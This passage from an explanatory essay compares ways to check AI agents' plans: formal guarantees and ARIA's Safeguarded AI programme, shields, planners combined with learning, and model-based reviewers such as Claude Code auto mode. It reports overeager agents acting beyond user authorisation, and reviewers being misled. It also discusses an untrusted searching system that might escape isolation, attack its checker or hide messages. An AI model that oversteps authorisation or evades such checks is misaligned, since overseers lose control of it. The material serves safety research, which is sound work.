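The policy passes, and a proof of this has to cover every state the policy can reach, every outcome of every action, and runs of any length, including the very rare runs in which archiving fails ten times in a row. Testing gives weaker evidence. About 3,000 runs without a loss would give 95% confidence that the risk of a loss is below 0.001, but only for disks like those tested.

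Nobody knows a failure rate exactly, so Dalrymple wants the world model to contain ranges of probabilities. A policy passes only if it meets the specification for every value in the range. If archiving fails between 1% and 10% of the time, the disk policy's loss probability could be as high as 0.0011, and the checker rejects the policy even though it may be safe on the actual machine. Reading the copy back twice lowers the worst case to about 0.00001 if the two readings fail independently. If the same fault can corrupt both readings, the worst case is still 0.0011, and a proof that assumes independence doesn't apply to the actual machine.

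Dalrymple also wants the specification to stop rewarding success beyond a reasonable probability, such as 98%. An agent that had to make the file's survival as likely as possible could always gain a little by copying it to more machines or taking control of the building's power supply. With a cap, the agent would gain nothing from such steps once it reached the required probability. The policy would also shut down after a set time, so that people could change course.

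### Letting an untrusted system search

Finding a safe policy for a complicated world may require an AI system that nobody trusts. Dalrymple argues for using one anyway because proofs, like plans, can be much easier to check than to find. The system submits its policy with a certificate, a mathematical object that lets a simple program confirm that the policy is safe in the model of the world.

For the disk policy with a 2% failure rate, a certificate can assign each situation a number that is never negative and is 1 if the file is lost. From every situation, the average number one step later must be no higher than the current number. The average then never rises during a run, so the probability of losing the file is at most the number at the start.

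| Situation | Claimed number | Average one step later |
|---|---|---|
| No copy yet, about to archive | 0.0005 | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Archiving failed, about to read back | 0.02 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0105 |
| Good copy exists | 0 | 0 |
| File lost | 1 | 1 |

No average is higher than the number beside it, so the certificate proves that the risk is at most 0.0005. This bound is more than twice the true risk but still under the limit. If the AI system had claimed 0.0001 in the first row to make its policy look safer, the checker would have calculated an average of 0.0004 and rejected the certificate.

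Mathematicians call this type of certificate a supermartingale. When a system is too complicated for anyone to write one by hand, a neural network can learn it, as Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan of a British research programme. The AI does the searching, which is the hard part, and the checker stays small. But checking gets harder as the model grows. The disk has four situations, while a power grid has infinitely many because voltages vary continuously, so the checker must prove the inequality for whole regions of them at once.

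The searching system might also try to escape or attack the checker. Dalrymple would run it in an isolated computing environment and require formal proofs that both the environment's software and the checker work correctly. He would also limit the complexity of the policies that leave the environment, so the system could not hide long messages in them. These measures would not remove gaps in the specification. A commenter on the architecture warned that a system able to find such a policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem.

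*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the approach as a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. For the disk, these are the failure rates, the formula and the program that checks the table. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The model can also include things the real system never does, as long as it includes everything the system might do.

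### Who puts the values into the specification

A commenter on Dalrymple's list described a catastrophe that seems especially hard to specify, in which AI systems spread manipulative ideas until everyone is effectively insane. A condition that rules this out has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The commenter doubted that anyone could write such a condition without first specifying human values or working out what makes a philosophical argument correct.

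Dalrymple replied that the design accepts only one kind of argument from the searching system, namely that a particular policy, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. People debate values earlier, while they draft the specification with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans.

The reply answers the worry that a superintelligent system might talk people into approving its plan, but it does not supply the missing condition against manipulation. If the drafters cannot define manipulation, a policy that manipulates people may satisfy everything they wrote. Dalrymple therefore relies on two further protections. First, the world model would leave human behaviour largely uncertain, so the search would have little information for planning propaganda. He concedes that someone could misuse the design by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.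 Second, the search would penalise policies for pushing events away from the course they would have taken without powerful AI.

The commenter asked how anyone would define this distance, since almost every useful action changes the future in many small ways. Someone replied with other reasons for optimism but conceded that they did not directly answer the question.

Dalrymple also asks for a specification that covers only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than all of human values. Even this could be long, and people already judge formal statements of a few hundred lines badly. The reply in the discussion of the architecture is that people's informal judgements are inconsistent too, and that laws have reduced harm by clearly prohibiting the worst acts. The discussion also cites Google's code, in which at least three people are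 said to have reviewed each of several billion lines. The comparison is imperfect because people often find faults in code by running it, whereas they may not notice a condition missing from a specification until the policy has done harm.

In Dalrymple's architecture, some AI services would look for conditions missing from the current specification by generating courses of events that satisfy it but people would probably reject. For the disk, such a service might show the owner a run that publishes the private file, and the owner could then forbid publishing it before any agent acted.

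People also disagree about what to allow. Dalrymple suggests a bargaining procedure in which one randomly selected person decides if no agreement is reached. A commenter objected that this would give a few fanatics enormous influence. If they wanted a powerful AI to torture heretics, everyone else might accept very bad terms to avoid the risk of a fanatic being selected.

### How much of the world a proof can cover

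Another commenter doubted that such proofs are feasible even in principle, because the world has too many states to examine one by one. A checker could stop when its time ran out and leave some states unexamined, or it could group similar states, in which case the result would depend on how good the groups were.

Dalrymple answered that a checker can group states without losing soundness. One method records the lowest and highest probability of moving from each group to every other, and the checker assumes the worst case within those limits. Coarse groups make the bounds more pessimistic, so the checker rejects more safe policies, but it still does not pass an unsafe one. The project might then produce nothing useful, but it would not release a dangerous system. He agreed that existing methods would not scale well and said the hard part was a framework for building the world model. He put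 the plan's chance of working in time at about 30%.

The ranges in the model must be wide enough that any harmful policy fails in at least one of the possible worlds, and narrow enough that some useful policy succeeds in all of them. The disk policy that reads the copy back once passes if archiving fails at most 9% of the time, but not if it might fail 10%. One commenter observed that if the right balance exists for the whole world, someone should also be able to demonstrate it in a much smaller example.

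A proof also needs a link to the system that people use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what any proof depends on, including its assumptions, its simplifications and the match between the formal model and the deployed system. The paper treats these limits as the conditions that make formal evidence meaningful, since people can inspect them. Such inspection works best when the system is itself formal, as software is. For a power grid, engineers can compare equations from physics with measurements. Nobody has equally good equations for how a population will react to a rumour, and people may change their behaviour once they learn what a policy does. Leaving human behaviour uncertain, as Dalrymple proposes, avoids false precision but makes a proof harder to obtain, because the worst case then includes people doing almost anything.

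Current checks on agents guarantee far less. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful. Runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it works, was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one step or a short stretch of behaviour.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

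The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with £59 million. The programme's director, Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). According to Innovate UK KTN's call for research proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The hope was to provide safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Nine research teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

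ARIA then changed the plan twice. In late 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which had an £18 million budget. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme put the money into its mathematical tools instead.

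ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. That phase was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This weakens the original case considerably, because a gatekeeper cannot protect against AI systems whose developers do not use it.

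By late 2026 the programme's main work was an open-source toolkit for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theory work as a single, dissertation-length definition of the formal languages. Some theory projects had closed, and others were still active. One applications team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA had not reported a gatekeeper controlling a real supply chain or power grid.

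The new applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Earlier results make cybersecurity a more promising place to start. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also predicts that AI-written code will make formal verification cheaper and more widely practical, but warns that verification cannot eliminate every risk.

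*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from ARIA, describes how developers of Lean, a language for writing programs and formal proofs, recently used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. They then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The theorem's input and output are both data, so it needs no model of the weather or human behaviour. Ammann still hopes to extend such methods to energy grids, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in 2027. She leaves open how fast that can happen, and whether the most advanced AI models will stay steerable enough through 2030 to help with the work.

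## The case for searching for policies that satisfy both objective and check

In Dalrymple's design, the AI system has the specification from the start and can look for a policy that satisfies it. Designers of much smaller agents can likewise build a planner's check into the agent's search. If the check comes only at the end, the agent wastes effort on plans that fail, and it may end up doing nothing even though a good plan exists.

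In the disk example with the improved scores, deleting the file alone scores 0.9, publishing it first scores 0.2 and archiving it first scores 0.7. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring plan proposes deleting the only copy. The validator rejects the plan, the policy proposes it again, and the disk stays full. Retrying helps only if the policy sometimes proposes something else. If one proposal in 20 is valid, the agent needs 20 attempts on average. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it makes high-scoring plans more likely and the others rarer.

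Joint search uses the check to help choose what the agent does. A designer can filter many proposals, limit the learner's actions, or train the policy on the check's results. Filtering and limiting keep the agent from running plans that fail in the planner's model, while training only makes such plans less common.

### Generate and filter

The simplest method needs no change to the learned system. The policy produces, say, ten plans for the task, the validator discards those that fail, and the agent runs the remaining plan with the highest learned score.

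The chosen plan is always valid in the model, but it is only the best plan in the sample. In the disk example, if archiving is not among the ten sampled plans, the chosen plan is publishing, with a score of 0.2. A minimum score would not reliably prevent this, because learned scores have no fixed threshold for an acceptable plan.

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a sample contains a valid plan. An LLM with 8 billion parameters planned household tasks, such as attaching a camera to a tripod, for a simulated robot. The LLM wrote ten plans for each task, and a symbolic program checked whether each one was valid. The table gives the results in per cent for two sets of tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark.

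| Result | BEHAVIOR-100 | BEHAVIOR-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| A single plan passes | 85.4 | 91.4 |
| At least one of two passes | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| At least one of five passes | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| At least one of ten passes | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| All ten pass | 61.0 | 76.3 |

On BEHAVIOR-100, all ten sampled plans failed in 3% of cases. If each plan had the same independent 85.4% chance of passing, all ten would fail only about four times in a billion. The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, and drawing more samples helps least on those tasks.

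Shi and colleagues also used a filter of this kind to prepare training data, but they kept the shortest response that passed. Their figures show how often filtering finds a valid plan, but not whether a learned score would pick a good one from the plans that pass.

### How PACT chooses a plan

In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) combine a language model's plans with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They tested their system, PACT, on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal square without falling into a hole.

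The policy moves the agent while a small language model prepares a plan. The language model suggests one move at a time, and a hand-written simulator computes where each move leads. PACT then simulates the whole plan to check that every move is possible and that the route avoids the holes and reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the language model receives the error and repairs the plan or writes a new one. Once a plan passes, PACT follows it instead of the policy.

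PACT runs the first plan that passes verification. Gavenski and colleagues describe no step that ranks several verified plans, and the trained policy never scores them. The policy mainly affects when the agent waits for a plan. PACT runs the policy's network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the agent stops and waits for a plan. If no plan arrives within a time limit, the policy takes over again.

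In FrozenLake, this way of choosing does little harm because any route to the goal earns the same reward. But the disk agent would carry out whichever plan the language model generated first, and if that plan was to publish the file and then delete it, PACT would publish private data.

The table gives the average reward, which is the share of games in which the agent reached the goal. On the slippery map, the agent sometimes slides in a direction it did not choose.

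| Method | 6×6 map | 6×6 map, slippery | 8×8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| SayCan | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

SayCan ranks the language model's suggested moves by the trained policy's estimate of future reward, but it never commits to a verified plan. ASK consults the language model about a single move when the policy is uncertain. On the slippery map, the language model supplied about 60% of the moves in both SayCan and PACT, but PACT reached the goal far more often. Gavenski and colleagues credit PACT's commitment to verified plans for the lead, though its hand-written simulator may also account for part of it. An ordinary search program with the same simulator could find a route across 64 squares almost instantly, so the results are weak evidence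 about problems where planning is hard.

PACT also lets the policy act without a check, both before a plan is ready and after the time limit. When the agent has left the planned route, the language model guides it back one move at a time. These choices keep the agent moving, but they let it take some actions that haven't been verified. A disk agent built this way could delete the only copy while the language model was still writing a plan.

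### Limiting the choices with DARLING

Filtering discards bad plans only after the learned system has proposed them. DARLING, the method Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) present in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, removes the bad options before learning begins. A planner determines which actions are reasonable in each state, and reinforcement learning finds which of them work best.

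The planner first finds the length l of the shortest plan, then lists every plan of at most μ × l steps. Leonetti and colleagues set μ to 1.5. They include longer plans because a plan with more steps can work better in practice, as when a robot takes a detour around a crowded corridor.

A second program discards redundant plans, meaning those that would still be valid with a run of consecutive steps removed. It then merges the rest into a partial policy, which lists the actions that at least one of these plans takes in each state. The learner can choose only from the actions listed for its current state, and it improves its choices using the rewards it receives. If an action has an unexpected result and the agent reaches a state with no list, the planner runs again from that state and adds the new plans.

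On the disk, the shortest plans have two steps, so the planner lists plans of up to three steps. Four of these make two copies before deleting the file, and the filter discards all four because one copy is enough. The partial policy then allows archiving or publishing at the start and deleting once a copy exists, so the agent never tries to delete the file before copying it.

Every permitted action comes from a plan that reaches the goal, so in the model the goal remains reachable after each step. The agent may combine parts of different plans and take longer than any of them, or even go in circles, but the penalty for each extra step trains it to avoid these delays.

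Leonetti and colleagues demonstrated DARLING on a 20×20 grid with a wall and a door. Without the planner, the agent could reach 400 squares and had 1,526 possible moves. DARLING reduced these to 53 squares and 106 moves. Over the first five attempts, the agent using DARLING averaged a reward of about −100, while the unrestricted learner averaged about −2,250 because it wandered over the whole grid.

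The door was closed at first but became more likely to be open as the experiment went on, until going through it was the better route. DARLING switched to the new route after about 400 attempts. The unrestricted learner was still using the old one when the experiment ended after 800. To discover the new route, it would have had to make eight moves in a row that it rated as bad. DARLING's partial policy did not allow it to turn back halfway, so after one exploratory step towards the door it had to keep going.

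Learning also made up for mistakes in the planner's model. In a simulated building, the planner assumed that someone would open a closed door if the robot asked. Nobody did, and a robot that only planned could wait at the same door until the attempt timed out. The learning robots lost a point for each second of every failed 30-second wait, and eventually they tried another way. In a real office building, Leonetti and colleagues found that planning alone often failed and learning alone often took too long. With DARLING, the robot quickly learned to carry out all its tasks.

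The planner can also exclude the best policy. If the best route has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest one, the agent never finds it. A larger μ lowers this risk but gives the planner more plans to list and the learner more options to try. Leonetti and colleagues accept the loss because finding the best policy among all possible ones is often infeasible.

A greater danger in applying DARLING to irreversible actions is that its learner finds out what an action is worth by taking it. The disk model has no fact for privacy, so publishing is permitted, and the agent would have to publish the file at least once to discover that people object. A reward model that scored the plan beforehand would make that unnecessary in this case.

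### Shielding

DARLING's planner searches for ways to reach a goal. A shield is a program that searches for ways a run could go wrong and blocks actions that might lead there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields from a temporal logic specification and a simplified model of the environment.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. Opening the valve adds one or two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. A learner controls the valve and tries to save energy, but nobody tells it how energy use depends on the water level.

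The shield has to plan ahead. At 94 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. If two litres come in each second and none flow out, the tank reaches its limit. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres.

To calculate such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment produces any observation that the model permits, and the agent then chooses an action. The algorithm starts with every state in which the agent has not yet broken the specification. It removes each state from which the environment could leave the agent no action that stays in the set. Removing one state can expose others, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent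 can always avoid a violation. After observation l in state g, the shield allows these actions:

allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ gives the next state of the game. The water-tank game has 602 states.

The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of allowed actions, or after the learner and replace unsafe ones. In the second arrangement, the learner can submit a ranking, and the shield runs the highest-ranked action that is safe. This is joint search applied to one action at a time. For the disk, the specification could be:

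G (on-disk ∨ backed-up)

G means "always" and ∨ means "or", so the file must always exist somewhere. If the agent ranks deleting first, archiving second and publishing third, the shield skips deleting and archives the file. A copy exists in the next step, so the shield then allows the deletion.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- In two small grid worlds, only the learners without a shield received negative rewards for unsafe moves. The shielded ones also tended to learn faster.
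- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.
- In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It did not change the learner's performance.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

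Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. These problems are small, and shields can grow large when the specification or model is complex. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

DARLING's planner handles uncertainty by making optimistic assumptions, such as that an unknown door is open, so that the learner does not miss a good option. A shield's model must instead include everything the environment might do. If archiving can fail without warning, an optimistic planner assumes that the copy exists and permits the deletion, whereas a shield permits it only after an observation that rules out failure. If reading the copy back can give a false result, even 1% of the time, a shield of this kind never allows the deletion, because its decision depends on whether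 failure is possible, not on how likely it is.

A shield like the disk's guarantees safety but not liveness, so any progress towards the goal must come from the learner. Recent work on making shields more flexible includes *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) and *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

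### Training on the check's verdicts

Researchers can also use the check during training, so that the policy learns to propose valid plans. Verma, La and colleagues (2025) did this with the plan validator VAL in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*.

The researchers first trained LLMs on correct plans and on deliberately faulty ones, with explanations of why each action worked or failed. In the second phase, the LLM wrote out each plan as a series of states and actions, and VAL checked every step. They then trained the LLM on VAL's feedback, first to get the individual steps right and then to make the whole plan valid. One version of the feedback indicated only whether an action was valid, while the other identified the failed precondition or the effect that the LLM had got wrong.

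The table gives the percentage of valid plans on 100 test problems of each kind, after up to 15 rounds of feedback in training.

| Problem | LLM | Before training | Yes-or-no feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Llama 3 8B | 28 | 89 | 94 |
| Blocks World | GPT-4 | 35 | 84 | 91 |
| Disguised Blocks World | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 49 | 64 |
| Disguised Blocks World | GPT-4 | 3 | 44 | 59 |
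| Logistics | Llama 3 8B | 11 | 72 | 79 |
| Logistics | GPT-4 | 6 | 69 | 78 |

Training reduced wasted effort by cutting the number of Llama's 100 Blocks World plans that a validator would have refused from 72 to 6. Detailed feedback helped most on the disguised problems, where the LLM cannot rely on familiar names. In the tests, VAL graded the plans but did not return errors. More than a third of the plans for the disguised problems were still invalid, and an agent without a check would have tried to run them.

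Shi and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter planner in two stages. First, a larger LLM wrote several plans for each task, and the planner learned from those that passed the symbolic program's check. Then reinforcement learning used that program's results as the reward. The table gives the percentage of plans that reached the whole goal with no precondition errors.

| Model | BEHAVIOR-1000 | BEHAVIOR-100 |
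|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| After learning from filtered plans | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 94.3 |
| With an added reward for short responses | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Best larger model in the comparison | 93.8 | 97.5 |

The small model overtook every larger one on BEHAVIOR-1000 but not on BEHAVIOR-100, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. The BEHAVIOR-1000 test tasks were also used to monitor the reinforcement learning, so that score may be slightly too high. The same symbolic program supplied the rewards and graded the results. It measures whether plans are valid, and neither study trained on a learned score of which valid plans people would prefer.

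### Why a penalty is weaker than a rule

A designer who has both a learned score and a check might simply subtract points from plans that fail. With the learned score V(p), and C(p) equal to 1 for a plan that passes and 0 otherwise, the agent would choose the plan with the highest value of:

V(p) − λ(1 − C(p))

The penalty λ applies only to failing plans. In the disk example, it lowers the score for deleting the file alone and leaves the other scores unchanged.

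| Penalty | Delete | Publish, then delete | Archive, then delete | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | delete |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | delete |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | archive, then delete |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent still destroys the only copy, because that plan scores 0.8 after the penalty and the passing plan scores 0.7. Only a penalty above 0.2 changes the choice. In general, the penalty λ has to be larger than the difference in score between the best failing plan and the best passing one. That difference varies from task to task, and a search for high scores may find failing plans that outscore the passing ones by much more than the designer expected. A hard rule avoids this problem because it rejects every failing plan, whatever its score.

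Shi and colleagues' reward contains a penalty of this kind. A plan starts at −0.5 and gains up to 2.5 points in proportion to the share of the goal it reaches. It loses 1 point if any precondition fails and gains 0.5 if it reaches the whole goal.

| Outcome of the plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Whole goal, no errors | 2.5 |
| Whole goal, at least one error | 1.5 |
| 80% of the goal, no errors | 1.5 |
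| 60% of the goal, no errors | 1.0 |
| None of the goal, no errors | −0.5 |

An illegal plan that reaches the whole goal gets the same reward as a legal plan that reaches 80% of it, and more than a legal plan that reaches 60%. Shi and colleagues chose this balance so that the model would not learn to avoid errors by attempting less. This balance does little harm in training, where no robot carries out the plans. But if the same reward were used to choose which plan to run, a plan that the check rejects would sometimes score highest.

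Making the penalty very large can interfere with learning. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but the shielded learner did. An unshielded learner also has to take an unsafe action before it is penalized. Even when a shield blocks the action and the learner is penalized for choosing it, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

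Shi and colleagues give their reward for short responses only to plans that pass the check, so an invalid plan gains nothing from being brief. Adding this reward cut the average response on BEHAVIOR-1000 from 999 tokens to about 200 without lowering the share of valid plans. A designer could likewise give a learned score only to plans that pass, so that the disk agent gets 0.7 for archiving first, 0.2 for publishing first and 0 for deleting alone. This works only if valid plans have positive scores. If every score were 5 points lower, which the preference formula permits, archiving first would get −4.3 and a failing plan would still get 0. The reward for failing therefore has to be lower than every valid plan's score.

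### When no plan passes

Suppose the disk agent loses its network connection and can neither archive nor publish. It can still delete the file, but no plan reaches the approved goal.

When no plan in the model can complete the task, generate-and-filter samples until its budget runs out and then does nothing. DARLING's planner finds no plans, so the learner has no permitted actions. On a problem this small, the search can also show that the task is impossible in the model.

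The shield for the disk blocks the deletion but lets the agent wait indefinitely, because the file still exists while it waits. If the specification also required the agent to free the space within ten steps, the starting state would lie outside the winning region, and the designer would learn before the agent acted that no policy can meet the specification.

PACT's language model would keep trying to write a valid plan until the time limit, and the trained policy would then act without one. If that policy had learned from scores that favoured deletion, it would delete the file. A penalty has a similar weakness because, however large it is, the agent still picks the highest-scoring option. That option is deletion unless the agent can also do nothing and score better.

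A policy trained on the check's verdicts will also usually propose something, and partial credit can train it to propose the wrong thing. Deleting the file achieves one of the goal's two facts without violating a precondition, so Shi and colleagues' formula would give it 0.75, compared with −0.5 for doing nothing. Verma and colleagues recommend external verification and human oversight when people use such planners in practice, and they suggest combining their trained models with LLM-Modulo. The trained model would then need fewer rounds of criticism, and the critics could still reject the deletion.

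## The case for learned judgement as the check

The checks described so far use only what somebody has written in a formal language. In the disk example, the validator approves publishing the private file because the domain model has no fact for privacy. A reviewer who can read the sentence "do not share private data" would refuse that plan without any change to the domain model. Some researchers and companies therefore use a trained model as the reviewer, alone or with people.

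A commenter on the LessWrong proposal to put a classical planner in charge of an agent doubted that anyone could formally define not harming humans, and suggested writing detailed rules of behaviour in natural language instead. The agent's own system would review its plans against the rules. People would also review the plans with help from AI tools, which researchers call scalable oversight.

A rule in ordinary language can cover cases its author never thought of. "Do not share private data" applies to a public website, a misaddressed email and a screenshot in a group chat, whereas a domain model needs a separate effect for every action that might leak something. People can also change a rule in ordinary language by rewriting a sentence. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, describes the policies that companies can write for the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex,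 as plain text with no required structure. One example policy requires the user's explicit approval for any change to certain infrastructure files. Because the reviewer has to interpret the text, Vaughan advises companies to test a policy thoroughly before giving it to a team.

Some agents work in settings where nobody could list the possible actions. For example, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing may encounter any button on any website. *OSGuard* (2026) removes the need to write preconditions for the buttons by prompting a model with the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. The model then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe.

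### TrustAgent

In *TrustAgent*, Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an early reviewer of this kind. Its rules combine general principles from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with specific advice on housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry. One chemistry rule is never to return unused chemicals to the original container.

At each step, a search program retrieves the five rules most relevant to the user's request and the plan so far, which go into the planning LLM's prompt. GPT-4, acting as a safety inspector, then decides whether each rule applies to the proposed action and whether the action breaks it. If the action breaks a rule, the inspector names the rule and explains the problem, and the planner revises the action. If the planner keeps repeating the same mistake, the process stops.

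Hua and colleagues tested the system on 70 tasks. GPT-4 simulated the tools and scored each run for safety, from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). With GPT-4 as the planner, the average safety score rose from 2.15 to 2.56, and with GPT-3.5 it rose from 1.22 to 2.02. Average helpfulness changed little for either, although GPT-4's fell from 1.90 to 1.24 on household tasks.

Those gains combine the effects of the inspector and of putting rules in the planner's prompt. Hua and colleagues also tested the two separately on the medical tasks. The table gives the safety scores.

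| Planner | No safety measures | Rules in the prompt only | Inspector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 2.04 |
| Claude 2 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| Claude Instant | 1.73 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2.30 |

With GPT-4 as the inspector, scores on the medical tasks rose for every planner except GPT-4 itself, whose score fell. That drop may be chance, since the medical tasks are only part of the 70. GPT-4 also graded all the results, so the scores would not reflect any danger it tends to overlook.

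Hua and colleagues concede that rules written in ordinary language may be enforced inconsistently, because words such as "harm" and "humanity" have many possible readings. People writing a formal specification have to decide what such words mean before the agent starts, whereas a model reviewing plans against an ordinary-language rule interprets them case by case and may not interpret them the same way each time.

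### Claude Code's auto mode

Companies now use model-based review on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for those approvals. Fixed rules first let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which programmers can review later. A classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model judges everything else before it runs.

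The classifier's instructions include a list of trusted systems, more than twenty rules about what to block, and a few exceptions. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning at length. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks for human input.

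Anthropic measured both kinds of error using harmless actions from its employees' normal use, real overeager actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic data leaks.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions allowed (of 52) | Data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

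The second stage removes nearly all the needless refusals but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. A symbolic validator would need facts stating what the user has authorised. It would make the same mistake unless those facts came from a person, or from a program that reads the conversation more accurately than the classifier did.

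Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable also depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

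OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex, which runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved about 99% of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. They write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. Their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the researchers don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

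### How well current models plan

The 2023 and 2024 papers arguing that LLMs cannot plan also gave designers a reason to distrust an LLM's judgement of plans. Corrêa and colleagues examined how outdated that evidence has become. They gave each model 360 tasks, with one attempt at each and no tools. The table shows how many valid plans each model produced.

| System | Normal names | Random names |
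|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The tasks are also much larger than those in the early studies. The Blocks World problems in PlanBench, the usual test set at the time, have at most 5 blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for moving passengers by lift, has 1,729 steps.

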